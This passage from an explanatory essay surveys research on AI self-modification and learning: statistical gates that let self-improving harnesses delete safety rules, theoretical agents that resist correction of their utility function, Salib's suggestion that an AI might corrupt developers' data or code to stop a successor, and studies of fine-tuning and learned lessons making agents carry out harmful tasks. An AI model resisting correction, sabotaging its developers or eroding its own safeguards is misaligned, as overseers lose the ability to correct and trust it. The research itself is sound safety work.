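The theorem covers generalisation, meaning whether performance on known examples predicts performance on new ones. It doesn't cover whether the system is pursuing the right goal. Suppose a company trains a model to predict which messages users will click, when it should have trained it to predict which ones they find useful. Every change could meet both conditions and make the model better at predicting clicks. The conditions don't ensure safety either, because a version that leaks more passwords can pass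 if the error measure doesn't count leaks.

### Testing a hundred changes

The thresholds in Two-Gate hold for the whole permitted family at once, which is why they are so demanding. A less demanding approach is to test only the changes that the system actually proposes, but then the risk of a mistake grows with each test. Suppose a gate wrongly accepts a useless change 5% of the time, and the system proposes 100 useless changes. On average, five will pass. If the tests are independent, the chance that at least one passes is

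1 − 0.95^100 ≈ 99.4%

This matters because a system builds on the changes it has accepted. A developer can deal with the problem by setting a total budget for mistakes and giving each change a share. For example, the gate could accept the kth change with a false-acceptance rate of

0.05 / (k(k + 1))

The first proposed change is allowed a 0.025 chance of being accepted if it is useless, the second about 0.0083, and the tenth about 0.00045. The limit for the kth change is 0.05 × (1/k − 1/(k + 1)), so the middle terms cancel in the sum and the total never exceeds 0.05. The chance of ever accepting a useless change therefore stays at or below 5%, however many changes the system proposes. But the hundredth change is allowed only about 0.000005, so it needs far stronger evidence than the first.

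Even with a single change, a developer can also make too many mistakes by running the old and new versions on one task after another, checking the results each time, and stopping as soon as the new version seems better. An ordinary statistical test assumes that the developer chose the number of tasks beforehand. Each extra check is another chance for luck to produce a convincing result. An "anytime-valid" test stays reliable however often the developer checks and whenever the developer stops.

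One way to build such a test is as a series of bets. The gate starts with one unit of imaginary money. On each task where exactly one version succeeds, it bets half its money on the new version, so the money grows by half if the new version succeeds and falls by half if the old one does. If the new version is no better than the old one, the money doesn't grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 units is at most 1 in 20. A gate that accepts the change on reaching 20 units therefore has a false-acceptance rate of at most 5%, even if it checks after every bet.

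The two ideas work together. With the budget above, the first change needs 40 units, or at least 10 wins in a row, while the hundredth needs 202,000 units, or at least 31 wins in a row. So the hundredth change can still pass if it is clearly better, but a small improvement with mixed results would need a very long test.

*SGM* (2025) presents a "Statistical Gödel Machine" that uses this approach. It replaces Schmidhuber's proof with statistical evidence and limits the chance of ever accepting a change that doesn't improve the chosen objective. The paper warns that developers should also consider how harmful a mistake would be, how many useful changes the gate accepts, and how much it takes to gather the evidence. So far, the method has had only a short demonstration on a limited set of tasks.

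Sengupta's system builds on the Statistical Gödel Machine and keeps its base model frozen. Its adapter is a set of probabilities for choosing among short written instructions, such as different strategies for a task. Each round, the software can accept a change, reject it, wait for more evidence, or report that it has found no solution. It records the decision in a certificate, along with the share of the error budget it has spent and other measurements. An auditor can later use these certificates to reconstruct why the system changed.

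Sengupta is cautious about the gate's statistical guarantees. Once a change takes effect, the agent acts differently, so the data for the next test come partly from the agent's own changes. The theorems behind the gate assume that the data come from elsewhere, and whether they still hold is an open question. A gate also can't create new abilities, because it only selects among things the frozen model can already do.

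The paper's results don't show how well the harness gate works, because Sengupta left the gate out of these runs as it took too long. On 52 tasks from SWE-bench, the system solved 28 with GLM 5.2 and 34 with a GPT model, compared with 24 and 29 for a version without the added methods. Each figure comes from a single run, so part of the difference could be luck. The improvement may also come from the system's other methods, such as writing its own tests for a fault before trying to fix it.

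### Safeguards that the score doesn't measure

Better statistics can show that an improvement in the score is real, but not what the system gave up to get it. *Masked Erosion* (So, Liu and Long, 2026) set out to measure this problem by studying harnesses with several written rules against the same harm. As long as one rule is enough to prevent the harm, a gate detects almost no effect when the system deletes another. The paper calls such a deletion "masked" and the gradual loss of overlapping rules "masked erosion".

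In their first test environment, AppWorld, an agent carries out tasks in simulated apps such as Gmail and Amazon. Its notes contain login details, and in some tasks the details belong to another user. The harness has four safeguards:

- AUTH labels each note with its owner's name.
- VERIFY tells the agent to compare login details in its notes with the user's own before using them.
- PROFILE tells it to check whose account it is in after logging in.
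- CAUTION forbids it to use anyone else's details.

In the second environment, OpsSim, the agent deletes old files from a simulated computer service and may destroy something still in use. OpsSim also has four safeguards, including CONFIRM, an instruction to ask the owner before deleting anything.

The researchers measured how often harm occurred with each of the 16 possible combinations of safeguards. They then ran 411 loops of self-improvement with ten kinds of gate. Each loop normally lasted eight rounds, with 40 tasks per test, about four of which contained a trap. In 393 loops, the software proposed deleting one randomly chosen safeguard in each round, and the researchers recorded whether the gate allowed it. These loops show how gates respond to proposed deletions but don't measure how often real systems would propose them.

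With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash as the agent's model, either AUTH or VERIFY alone kept harm in AppWorld below the researchers' 5% limit. Deletions that left the agent protected caused new harm in 1.6% of trap tasks, compared with 42.2% for deletions that left it exposed. At the 1.6% rate, a gate that checked four trap tasks would detect new harm about 6% of the time.

The simplest gate accepted a change whenever the new version solved more tasks than the old one. It allowed 48% of the deletions in AppWorld, mostly by chance. Five of its six loops ended without enough protection, and four of those had no safeguards left. A gate with a proper statistical test allowed only 4% of the deletions, and none of its six loops lost protection. But this gate permitted a 5% error rate in every round, so errors would add up over time. The researchers' simulation gave a 19% chance of losing protection by round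 64. They also tried an anytime-valid betting test on single deletions, and it accepted at most 0.4% of them.

The statistical test stopped helping when the safeguards actually reduced task performance. In one version of OpsSim, the agent could take only three steps per task, so asking the owner for permission often left it too few steps to finish. DeepSeek solved 30% of the harmless tasks with all four safeguards and 100% with none. Deleting safeguards therefore counted as an improvement by the gate's measure, and the gate with the statistical test lost protection in 7 of 12 loops.

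More data made this worse. The researchers estimate the chance that the statistical gate accepts a change as

P ≈ Φ(g√n/σ − 1.645)

Here g is the real gain in task success, n is the number of tasks, σ measures how much results vary from task to task, and Φ converts the result to a probability using the normal curve. Suppose deleting a safeguard raises success by 10 points and σ is 0.4. The gate then accepts the deletion about 30% of the time with 20 tasks, 47% with 40 and 86% with 120. The experiments showed the same pattern. When CONFIRM reduced task success by 15 points, all six harnesses stayed protected if the gate used 20 tasks, but all six lost protection if it used 40.

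The researchers tried a gate that tested for harm as well as success by running 120 trap tasks on each new version. It kept every AppWorld harness protected under DeepSeek, but it still let overlapping safeguards disappear. The loss showed when the researchers ran the finished harnesses with a weaker model, Qwen3-30B, as a company might do to save money.

| Gate in the AppWorld loops | Loops that lost protection under DeepSeek | Average number of further deletions before protection fails | Misuse of login details under Qwen3-30B |
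|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts any higher score | 5 of 6 | 0.33 | 48% |
| Also rejects new harm in about 4 trap tasks | 1 of 6 | 0.83 | 40% |
| Also rejects harm in 120 trap runs | 0 of 6 | 1.17 | 21% |
| Also tests each version with one safeguard missing | 0 of 6 | 1.33 | 4% |
| Statistical test of success only | 0 of 6 | 1.83 | 0.4% |

Qwen, the weaker model, relied mainly on AUTH, so rules that were interchangeable for DeepSeek were not for Qwen. The gate in the last row rejects nearly everything, which works well in this environment because deletions bring almost no real gain. It would do much worse in the three-step version of OpsSim. The difference between models was small when the replacement was stronger, so this danger mainly applies to switching to a weaker model. The study covers only one type of harm in each of two environments. In three other tests, strong models avoided nearly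 all of the harm even without the written safeguards.

So and colleagues tested two remedies. One made the safety text read-only, so the system could rewrite the rest of its harness but not those lines. In four loops where DeepSeek could propose any rewrite, the finished harnesses caused no harm when run with DeepSeek and misused login details in only 1.9% of runs with Qwen3-30B. They also had the highest success rate on harmless tasks among the groups in which the model wrote its own changes. In the three-step version of OpsSim, making CONFIRM alone read-only kept all six loops protected and reduced task success by 5 points.

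Making text read-only switches off self-modification for only a few lines, and the rest of the system can still change. A developer has to know which lines matter, and even then the system may write something elsewhere that works against them. One of the four harnesses gained a tip discouraging "extra profile/account checks". The same thing happened with GEPA, a publicly available program that improves an agent's instructions. In three runs with no read-only safety text, GEPA kept the rules about login details word for word, but in two of them it rewrote the notes to tell the agent to log in with whatever details the notes contained. DeepSeek still followed the safety rules, while Qwen3-30B misused login details in 2 of 40 runs with one rewritten harness and 5 of 40 with the other, compared with none of 80 with the original.

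The other remedy was to test each proposed version several times, with a different safeguard missing each time, and accept it only if it remained safe in every case. This gate preserves overlapping protection, and none of its AppWorld loops lost protection. But in the three-step version of OpsSim, it kept three safeguards and reduced task success by 35 points. It also checked whether safeguards worked in combination, not whether their wording had changed, and it let the system weaken VERIFY in all three loops with free rewriting.

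In these experiments, read-only text was the cheaper choice for a developer who can identify one rule that is enough on its own. With either remedy, the developer still doesn't know whether the harness will be safe with a different model, since a rule that one model follows reliably may have little effect on another. So and colleagues therefore recommend retesting the whole harness whenever the model changes, even if the harness itself has not.

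## Does the switch hold as systems become more capable?

The LessWrong commenter expected the switch to work only until a system is so far beyond human ability that it can solve safe self-modification itself. Permissions, signatures and gates restrain today's models reasonably well. A more capable system might get around them, or might extend its abilities without touching anything they protect. The risk depends partly on whether such a system would have any reason to change itself. Its developers might also have it build its own replacement.

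### A powerful AI that doesn't improve itself

AI safety researchers use the term "known-algorithm non-self-improving" AI, or KANSI, for a powerful system that runs on algorithms people understand and doesn't modify itself extensively. It gets its power in some other way, such as by running on a very large number of computers. For example, a company might run something like deep learning on a cluster the size of Google's or Amazon's and use it to design nanotechnology. Staff would continuously watch the system's processes and the problems it was working on, and wouldn't let it improve itself.

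The description allows learning by a fixed method. Today's language models fit it only partly, because engineers understand the training algorithm but not most of what the trained weights do.

If developers could build a capable system that learns but can't modify itself, several safety problems would become much simpler. One is reflective stability, which is whether a system that can examine and rewrite its own reasoning would choose to keep its goals. Another is ontology identification, which means finding the parts of a system's internal picture of the world that correspond to the things people care about. This is easier if the system isn't redesigning that picture. It is also easier to keep limiting a system's dangerous abilities if the system can't give itself new abilities.

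A KANSI system gives up whatever ability it could have gained by improving itself, and nobody knows how much that is. If self-improvement brings big gains early, a company with a KANSI design will fall behind a rival that allows self-improvement. If the gains come late, the KANSI design might reach a decisive level of ability first. This uncertainty is one reason the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studied the theory of safe AI, didn't confine its work to such designs.

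Developers also can't get a KANSI system just by intending to build one. People can't rewire their brains to do arithmetic faster, so they built calculators. An AI system that can't alter its own reasoning could likewise build tools for the work it does badly, as long as it has goals and can make things.

Suppose a coding assistant's weights and harness are read-only, and the assistant keeps losing track of large projects. It writes a script that indexes the project, ranks the files and suggests what to do next, and it runs the script before every step. If the script passes hard decisions to another language model, much of the thinking happens outside the assistant. No protected file has changed, so checking permissions and signatures would not reveal a problem. The developer could forbid the assistant to write scripts, but it needs to write them to do its job.

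To close this gap, the developer would need a corrigible system, one that accepts human correction and doesn't work around it. Otherwise people would have to supervise the system constantly and would probably still miss some cases. The gap mainly weakens limits on ability. A calculator doesn't change what its owner wants, and a script that indexes files probably won't change an assistant's goals either. A tool that chooses among plans could have more effect on what the assistant ends up pursuing.

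### Whether an agent would use the option

In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) doubt that designers can keep highly intelligent agents from finding ways to modify themselves. They think it's more reliable to build agents that don't want to, and they work out which agents those are. They assume an agent that can make any change to itself at any time. If that agent still refrains from harmful changes, a less capable agent with the same motives should too.

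In their model, an agent's policy is the rule that turns its whole history into its next action. An agent that learns by a fixed rule keeps the same policy throughout, so learning doesn't count as self-modification. At each step the agent chooses an action and can also choose a new policy or a new utility function, which scores each step from 0 to 1. It discounts later scores by a factor γ, so a constant score of c at every step is worth

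c + γc + γ²c + … = c / (1 − γ)

Their example is an agent that plays chess through a text interface and earns rewards for legal moves and wins. A bug in the interface lets it submit a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1. Whether it sends the command depends on how it values the future, and there are three kinds of agent:

- A hedonistic agent scores each future step with the utility function it will have by then.
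- An ignorant agent uses its present utility function, but predicts the future as if changing itself would not affect how it acts.
- A realistic agent uses its present utility function and predicts how its changed self would act.

Suppose γ is 0.9, good play earns 0.5 per step on average, and the agent can send the command along with an ordinary move. After the change it would play carelessly and earn only 0.1 per step by the original measure. With these invented numbers, the agents reach different decisions:

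| Agent | Value of staying the same | Value of sending the command | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 5 | 10 | Sends it |
| Ignorant | 5 | 5 | Indifferent, so it may send it |
| Realistic | 5 | 1.4 | Doesn't send it |

The realistic agent's total of 1.4 is 0.5 for the present step plus 0.9 × 1 for all the careless play that follows. The hedonistic agent expects a perfect score forever. After the change, its only goal may be to survive and keep receiving that score, which could make it hard to stop, or it may have no preferences at all, even about being shut down. The ignorant agent has no incentive to change itself but could do so by accident, for example by damaging its own circuits.

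Everitt and colleagues conclude that the option to self-modify is harmless if and only if the agent foresees the effects of a change and judges them by its current utility function. Such an agent may still change itself, perhaps to run faster, but it will pursue its original goal just as well after any change it makes. Designers therefore don't have to add a penalty for self-modification to the goal, and such a penalty might also block useful changes.

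Both conditions are hard to meet. The 9-billion-weight model that ruined its own accuracy in the weight-editing study didn't predict what its edit would do. The theorem also assumes that the agent knows which of its actions will modify it, and it covers only changes to the agent. The chess agent might still tamper with the chess program to make it report wins, without changing its own utility function.

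If its designers try to fix a mistake in its utility function, a realistic agent will resist, because the corrected version would score worse by the uncorrected measure. It may also turn off its own learning. Even if designers want the utility function to change as the agent finds out what people value, the agent judges by its current function, so it has a reason to modify itself to stop learning. It might also stop exploring, since trying uncertain actions usually lowers the reward it expects. In such cases, a developer needs to prevent self-modification to keep the agent learning.

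### Small mistakes that grow

Everitt and colleagues assume that the agent always takes the best available action. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, drop that assumption. They consider an agent whose every choice may fall short of the best one by up to ε. After t steps in which it could modify itself, the most value it may be losing is

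min( ε / γ^(t−1), 1 / (1 − γ) )

The loss can grow because of discounting. An agent with a discount factor γ of 0.9 counts a loss of 1 unit 22 steps from now as about 0.1 today. If it tolerates small mistakes today, it may accept a change that does serious damage later. With a tolerance ε of 0.01, the possible loss is 0.01 at the start, about 0.1 by step 23 and about 1 by step 45. By step 67 it reaches 10, which is everything the agent could have gained.

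Mistaken knowledge is less dangerous in this model. If the agent chooses perfectly but its utility function is wrong by up to ε, it loses at most 2ε/(1 − γ), or 0.2 with the same numbers, and the loss doesn't grow over time. The same is true for slightly wrong beliefs about its environment or the wrong discount factor. The agent keeps choosing what is best by its own nearly correct view, so it never adopts a change that looks worse by that view.

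These are worst cases, and an actual agent may do much better. Tětek and colleagues also assume that nobody corrects the agent. But their result means the guarantee no longer holds for any system that makes even small errors of choice, which probably includes systems well beyond human ability. They add that an agent with only a limited ability to modify itself may achieve almost any change given enough time. A developer who protects only some components therefore can't assume that the agent's changes to itself will stay small.

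### Salib's case for restraint

Many writers on AI risk expect capable systems to improve themselves, because more ability helps with almost any goal. *Won’t AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, takes this view and adds that people may not like the changes an AI wants to make to itself.

Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, argues the opposite in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024). He accepts the usual reasons for people to fear a more capable AI with different goals, and points out that an AI considering a more capable successor has the same reasons. When he writes that an AI "fears" something, he means only that it acts as if it did.

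Salib imagines an AI that makes paper clips and is considering building a better AI. If it copies its objective into the successor, and the objective rewards each system only for the clips it makes itself, the two will compete for metal. The AI could avoid this competition by retraining itself, so that only one system exists, or by giving both systems a single shared reward. But the better AI could still end up with a different goal through goal misgeneralisation, in which a system in training comes to pursue something that merely accompanied the reward. Perhaps the first AI made its clips by bending wire and now values bending. The better AI discovers that casting is faster and comes to value casting. It is then an improvement by the stated objective but fails to serve the first AI's actual goal.

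Goal misgeneralisation has occurred in experiments. Salib describes an agent that earned rewards for opening chests in a virtual world and needed one key for each chest. During training there were always more chests than keys, so every key was worth collecting. Researchers then put the agent in a world with twice as many keys as chests, and it kept collecting more keys than it could use.

The first AI could prevent this if it could find its real goals and copy them. But those goals are spread across billions of weights, and Salib argues that an AI would find them about as hard to read as people do. The later studies in which models edited weights don't change this much, because the models fixed performance faults and there was no evidence that they had located a goal.

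Salib's argument goes further than the theorem about realistic agents. A realistic agent turns down a change that it knows will harm its present goals, while the AI Salib describes turns down a major improvement until it can tell what the improvement would do to its goals.

Salib goes through the six possible orders in which AI systems could acquire three abilities: seeing the risk of improving themselves, improving themselves, and aligning the improved version with their own goals. He considers the order listed here by far the most likely, because nearly anyone can understand the risk, only a few people can advance the state of the art in AI, and nobody has solved alignment. He therefore predicts that progress will level off at about human ability if AI systems can influence it.

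Salib's argument applies to the gap in the LessWrong claim, the period when a system can get past the switch but can't yet modify itself safely. If he is right, the system would have its strongest reason to leave the switch alone during that period.

### Replies to Salib

Critics on the safety forums replied that an AI could improve a great deal without risking its goals, and that each safe improvement would make it better at judging the next. It could run on faster processors, gather better information about the world, attach a search engine, or train narrow systems for particular jobs. It could also make temporary copies of itself and have them deleted when a task was finished.

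Salib agrees that some changes carry less risk, but he thinks those changes are less likely to transform what a system can do. He also thinks that even a large increase in speed could alter a system's priorities. The critics have the stronger argument. Calculators and computers have transformed what people can do without changing their brains, and an AI that could write its own tools would have many more such options.

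Other critics suggested that the AI could change itself in small steps, check the result each time, and restore a backup if its goals had shifted. Salib answered that an AI whose goals had shifted wouldn't want to go back, because it would prefer the new ones. But the unchanged AI could make that decision if it stayed in charge, as the model in the study by Fan and colleagues did when it edited a copy of its weights. It would still need a test that reveals changed goals, and none exists for large models.

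Critics also pointed out that people understand the risk and build more capable AI anyway. Salib blames competition for this, and he thinks AI systems might cooperate better than people do. They might be able to show one another their code, or they might be copies of the same system and so able to predict one another. There may also be very few of them at first. But cooperation has to include every system able to improve itself, because any that don't care about preserving their goals will improve first.

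The most practical reply is that an agent can improve a system without realising that it is improving itself, as may have happened when the agent in Irregular's test replaced its own model. Salib accepts in a note that people might improve AI using narrow systems that are unaware of their own goals. He calls this a serious danger, but his argument covers only systems that plan around their goals.

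Salib's argument gives a developer some reason to expect restraint from an AI that has stable goals and understands the risk, but much less from a coding agent that treats its own model as one more piece of software. The restraint would also create a problem for developers, because an AI that fears a successor with other goals has the same reason to fear one that they build. Salib suggests that it might corrupt their data or put errors in their code to stop them. Everitt's realistic agent resists correction for a similar reason.

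### AI systems that work on their successors

So far, AI systems don't appear to be holding back their developers' progress. Anthropic says its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development as of August 2026, up from less than 1% in February (Raj, *AI is now building AI*, 2026).

The measure uses a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). At AL4, or "leads", Claude can do most of a task from start to finish after a general instruction, while a person supervises. At AL3, or "collaborates", it does large parts of the work under close direction. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above. None was at AL5, where, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging* (2026), a system would find a problem, decide what to do about it, build and test a solution, and put it into use by itself.

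The figure is rough. Mint reports that Anthropic built it from internal records such as Slack messages, and Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* (2026) notes that the industry has no standard method for measuring this. The figure measures how people and AI divide the work, not how much faster the work goes.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, and that a typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024. In March, 130 research staff estimated how much AI increased their output, and the median estimate was about four times what they would have produced without it. Anthropic thinks the eightfold and fourfold figures both overstate the real gain in speed, since more code isn't always more progress and people may overrate their own output.

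In a controlled test, Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster.

Anthropic also had a group of Claude agents work on the open problem of whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers spent about a week on it and closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best possible result. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, which cost about $18,000. But people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the result didn't carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

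Choosing what to work on is still mostly a human job. Anthropic looked at 129 moments when a researcher had chosen the wrong next step, and asked its models what they would have done instead. A separate Claude judged Mythos Preview's choice better than the researcher's in 64% of cases, compared with 51% for the best model five months earlier. Because Anthropic picked only researchers' mistakes, this shows that the models are improving but not that they have better judgement than the staff.

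This work doesn't alter the Claude model that does it. Its weights can stay frozen, with every permission and signature in place, while it writes the code that will train the next Claude. In the formula from Gao and colleagues, the update strategy f lies outside the agent, but here the agent writes part of f. Although each model is developed in the ordinary way, the series of models is increasingly modifying itself, with people supervising.

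A switch inside one system therefore doesn't restrict its successors. Even if the switch works perfectly, the kind of change that worried the commenter can still happen if the system is useful to the people who build its replacement, even if it isn't superhuman.

Only the work that people keep for themselves, such as choosing goals and deciding whether to release a model, stays fixed from one model to the next. AI already does part of the checking. An automated Claude reviewer reads every proposed change to Anthropic's code before it can take effect. Raj reports that about 30,000 agents were working on the company's main internal platform at any time in August. Software checked all their actions and blocked about one in 47,000, or at least 21,000 actions over the month. A second system flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week for further review, and about 50 of those went to people.

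Researchers disagree about how new it is for AI to help build AI. John Thickstun of Cornell University says that for years developers have used each generation of models to help write code for the next, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously* (2026). Anthony Aguirre, head of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from technology, thinks the important change is speed, because AI systems work much faster than people. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports that some observers see AI's growing role in research as a sign that full automation is coming.

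Progress could speed up well before full automation. METR (2026), an organisation that tests what AI models can do on their own, argued that a risk report Anthropic published in February overlooked the possibility of substantial acceleration before that point. It also found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no".

### The price of holding back

A developer loses little by stopping a model from editing its own weights, but would lose far more by keeping AI out of AI research. If AI doubled a company's pace, a rival that refused to use it would need a year to do what the company did in six months. If AI quadrupled the pace, the company would need only three months. Anthropic's staff survey probably overstates the true gain, but even a modest gain adds up if it lasts for years.

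Competition also puts pressure on the human checks that remain. If a share p of the work becomes s times faster and the rest stays the same, the whole becomes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Under Amdahl's law, the part of a job that isn't sped up limits how much faster the whole job can go. If AI makes 90% of the work ten times faster, the whole job goes about 5.3 times faster. If AI did that 90% instantly, the whole job would go only ten times faster, because people would be doing the other 10% at their old speed. Anthropic has already run into this limit because people can't review code as fast as Claude writes it, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* (2026). The more work a company automates, the more time it can save by cutting human review, and a company that keeps its reviewers will be slower than one that doesn't.

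Anthropic says it would slow or pause its work if its competitors verifiably did the same. It argues that a pause by one company would only change who is in front. OpenAI aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028 but admits it doesn't yet know how to reach full self-improvement safely. Elon Musk said in March 2026 that at his company xAI "every successive model is built by the one before it", and that the process might be fully automated by the end of the year and no later than 2027.

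Whether companies could agree to hold back depends on what each would prefer. In a prisoner's dilemma, each does better by going ahead whatever the others do, so the others can't rely on its promise to hold back unless someone can enforce it. In a stag hunt, each prefers to hold back as long as all the others do, and goes ahead only if it fears they won't. Salib suggests in a note that AI development may be closer to a stag hunt. Anthropic's conditional offer is consistent with a stag hunt, although a company in a prisoner's dilemma could make the same offer without meaning it.

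In a stag hunt, companies mainly need a way to check on one another. AI-led research is hard to check because it happens inside the company and leaves no mark on the finished product that a rival could inspect. Anthropic's index is a start, and the company wants other developers to publish similar figures. But Anthropic compiles the index from its own records, and it acknowledges the risk of using AI systems to evaluate work done by AI. A rival deciding whether to slow down would probably want figures compiled by someone else.

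## How much can learning alone change a system?

If self-modification is fully switched off and the system has no part in building a successor, but it keeps learning, then any change for the worse comes from learning alone.

### Byrnes's new president

Steven Byrnes thinks AGI will need continual learning, and that continual learning makes AGI harder to keep safe. He compares the system to a new president who sincerely wants to serve the people and resist corruption, but has no reliable way to control what they will want years later. The president can give an honest accountant their bank passwords and ask her to report anything suspicious, or arrange to meet regularly with a sensible friend. These precautions help a little, but only with problems the president anticipated.

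An AGI might be sincerely trying to act ethically when its developers start it up, and then read new books, have new ideas and meet new situations. Byrnes thinks it may still be trying to act ethically six months later, but he doesn't know how anyone could be sure. He expects the same difficulty with any substitute for continual learning that has similar effects.

Goal drift is a gradual change in what a system pursues. A president might accept a small favour and then a slightly larger one, without ever deciding to become corrupt. An AI system that learns from its users' approval could drift similarly if they approve of flattery slightly more often than honesty, because each update would push it a little further towards flattery.

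Learning can also change what a goal means while its wording stays the same, which is the ontological crisis the LessWrong commenter had in mind. For example, a system told to protect personal information might at first take this to mean names and phone numbers. It then learns that an age and a postcode can sometimes identify a patient. Its designers would want it to protect those too. But it might conclude that almost any fact can identify someone and refuse to share anything, or it might conclude that nothing can be anonymous and stop trying to protect information. The original goal doesn't settle which conclusion is right, because its designers wrote it in terms of the system's old concepts.

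Byrnes doubts that people could supervise such changes by reading the system's thoughts, because the system would have invented many of its own concepts. He compares the task to judging Magnus Carlsen's chess from a printout of the connections in his brain. One reader replied that supervisors could instead train the system to predict things people do understand, such as the future climate, and Byrnes revised his text in response. The reader admitted, however, that a complete list of what people care about might be too hard to write.

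The comparison with a president shows that nobody can guarantee learning won't change a system for the worse, but not how likely such a change is. Many presidents are still honest when they leave office. To estimate the likelihood for AI systems, researchers have to let them learn and measure what happens.

### Narrow lessons, broad effects

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on code with security flaws. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, such as recommending violence as a way to make money quickly. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. The fine-tuning took 6,000 examples, according to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026). Misaligned answers made up 20% of responses to eight questions the researchers had selected, and 6% of responses to 48 questions they had registered in advance.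 The 6% figure is the better guide to how common the behaviour was.

When Betley's team presented the same code as material for a security course, the broad effect largely disappeared, so the flawed code alone can't explain it. The 2026 paper found that training on four unrelated subjects strengthened a small set of directions in the model's hidden state that existed before any fine-tuning. Removing these directions throughout fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, and adding them to a model without fine-tuning produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time. On this account, narrow training can have broad effects because it strengthens a bad character the model could already play.

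The size of the effect varies enormously between models. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight open models on 13 sets of training data known to cause it. They then measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, discrimination and flattery, and left out test items on the same subject as the training data. If r is how often a model showed a behaviour before fine-tuning and r′ is how often it did so afterwards, the change is

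Δ = (r′ − r) / (1 − r)

Δ measures how far a behaviour has moved from its starting rate towards 100%, so a rise from 20% to 60% gives a Δ of 0.5. The average Δ ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B down to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. Larger models were not clearly safer. Models trained on the same questions with good answers hardly changed, so the content of the answers caused the increases, not fine-tuning itself.

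Both ends of this range need caveats. Ministral also lost 6.7 percentage points on tests of general ability, so some of its bad answers may reflect incompetence. The fine-tuning method may have had little effect on Qwen3.8-27B, which has an unusual architecture. Gemma-4-31B had the second-lowest average, at 0.079, but its Δ for deception was 0.425. The eight models had deceived in 46% to 70% of cases before fine-tuning, so Gemma's rate rose by between 13 and 23 percentage points. Each combination of model and data was trained only once, so chance may account for some of the differences.

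The same study gives a reason to distrust quick checks. Averaged over the eight models, fine-tuning on insecure code produced almost no misaligned answers to Betley's eight original questions, but it gave a Δ of 0.18 for discrimination. A developer who repeated only the original test would have missed the change in discrimination.

Few developers would knowingly train an assistant on thousands of flawed programs, but *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) found that models can become less safe through something closer to ordinary continual learning. In one of the systems it studied, Absolute-Zero, a single model sets itself coding problems and trains on its attempts to solve them. Models trained this way became less safe on standard tests, even when the problems contained nothing harmful. The decline was gradual in models tested every 10 steps over 200 steps of training.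 Absolute-Zero begins with models that have had little training as assistants, so they had less safe behaviour to lose. But Llama 3.1 70B, a finished assistant, also became less safe after training on planning tasks from environments that another system generated.

SEAgent, which learns to operate a computer by practising the steps it got wrong, changed more visibly. After this training, it carried out some harmful instructions it had previously refused and clicked on phishing websites it had avoided.

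A gate that compares each version only with the one before can miss a gradual decline. Suppose each update lowers the share of harmful requests a model refuses by 0.1 percentage points, too little for a test to detect. With an update every five hours, as at Cursor, the model would go through 144 updates in 30 days and lose about 14 points. The 0.1-point figure is invented, but the steady decline in Absolute-Zero suggests that small losses don't always cancel out.

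### Examples in the prompt

A model with frozen weights can also learn bad behaviour from its context. Shao and colleagues wrote 40 test cases about sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each case gave the model a record of past actions and the feedback on them, followed by a new request. Seven leading models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, acted against the interests of the user or the business in 71.8% of cases on average when given these records, but were never unsafe without them. In one medical case, Gemini told a user who had been shot to breathe deeply, because reassurance had worked well in the past.

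The researchers designed the records to mislead, so the 71.8% measures how easily past success can mislead a model, not how often it would. The figure fell to 51.4% when the prompt told the models to treat the records as references and decide for themselves.

Records can do damage even when they aren't misleading. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let agents collect their own experience from harmless tasks on websites or in a simulated household. For each new task, the software put the three most relevant lessons from this experience into the prompt. The researchers then gave the agents harmful tasks, and all seven models tested carried out more of them with the lessons than without.

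A longer prompt can itself make a model less reliable. To check for this, Zhao and colleagues replaced the lessons with extra description of the same length. The table gives the share of harmful web tasks that five of the models carried out.

| Model | No lessons | Lessons from harmless tasks | Extra text of the same length |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37% | 51% | 38% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17% | 22% | 17% |
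| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48% | 64% | 49% |
| Qwen3-235B | 39% | 51% | 41% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65% | 79% | 68% |

The extra text made little difference, so the content of the lessons caused the drop in safety. Zhao and colleagues think this is because the lessons show how to complete a task and never when to refuse one. For example, instructions for lighting something in a kitchen are harmless until someone asks the agent to start a fire. Giving the model more lessons at a time made it less safe, even though each lesson was harmless.

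Some of the increase reflects greater skill. In household tasks where an agent had gone from safe to unsafe, the researchers found that 18% to 39% of the changes, depending on the model, came mainly from better formatting. The agent had previously failed to write its commands correctly and learned how from the lessons. Its willingness to do harm may not have changed. Better formatting explained fewer of the changes on websites, at most 17%.

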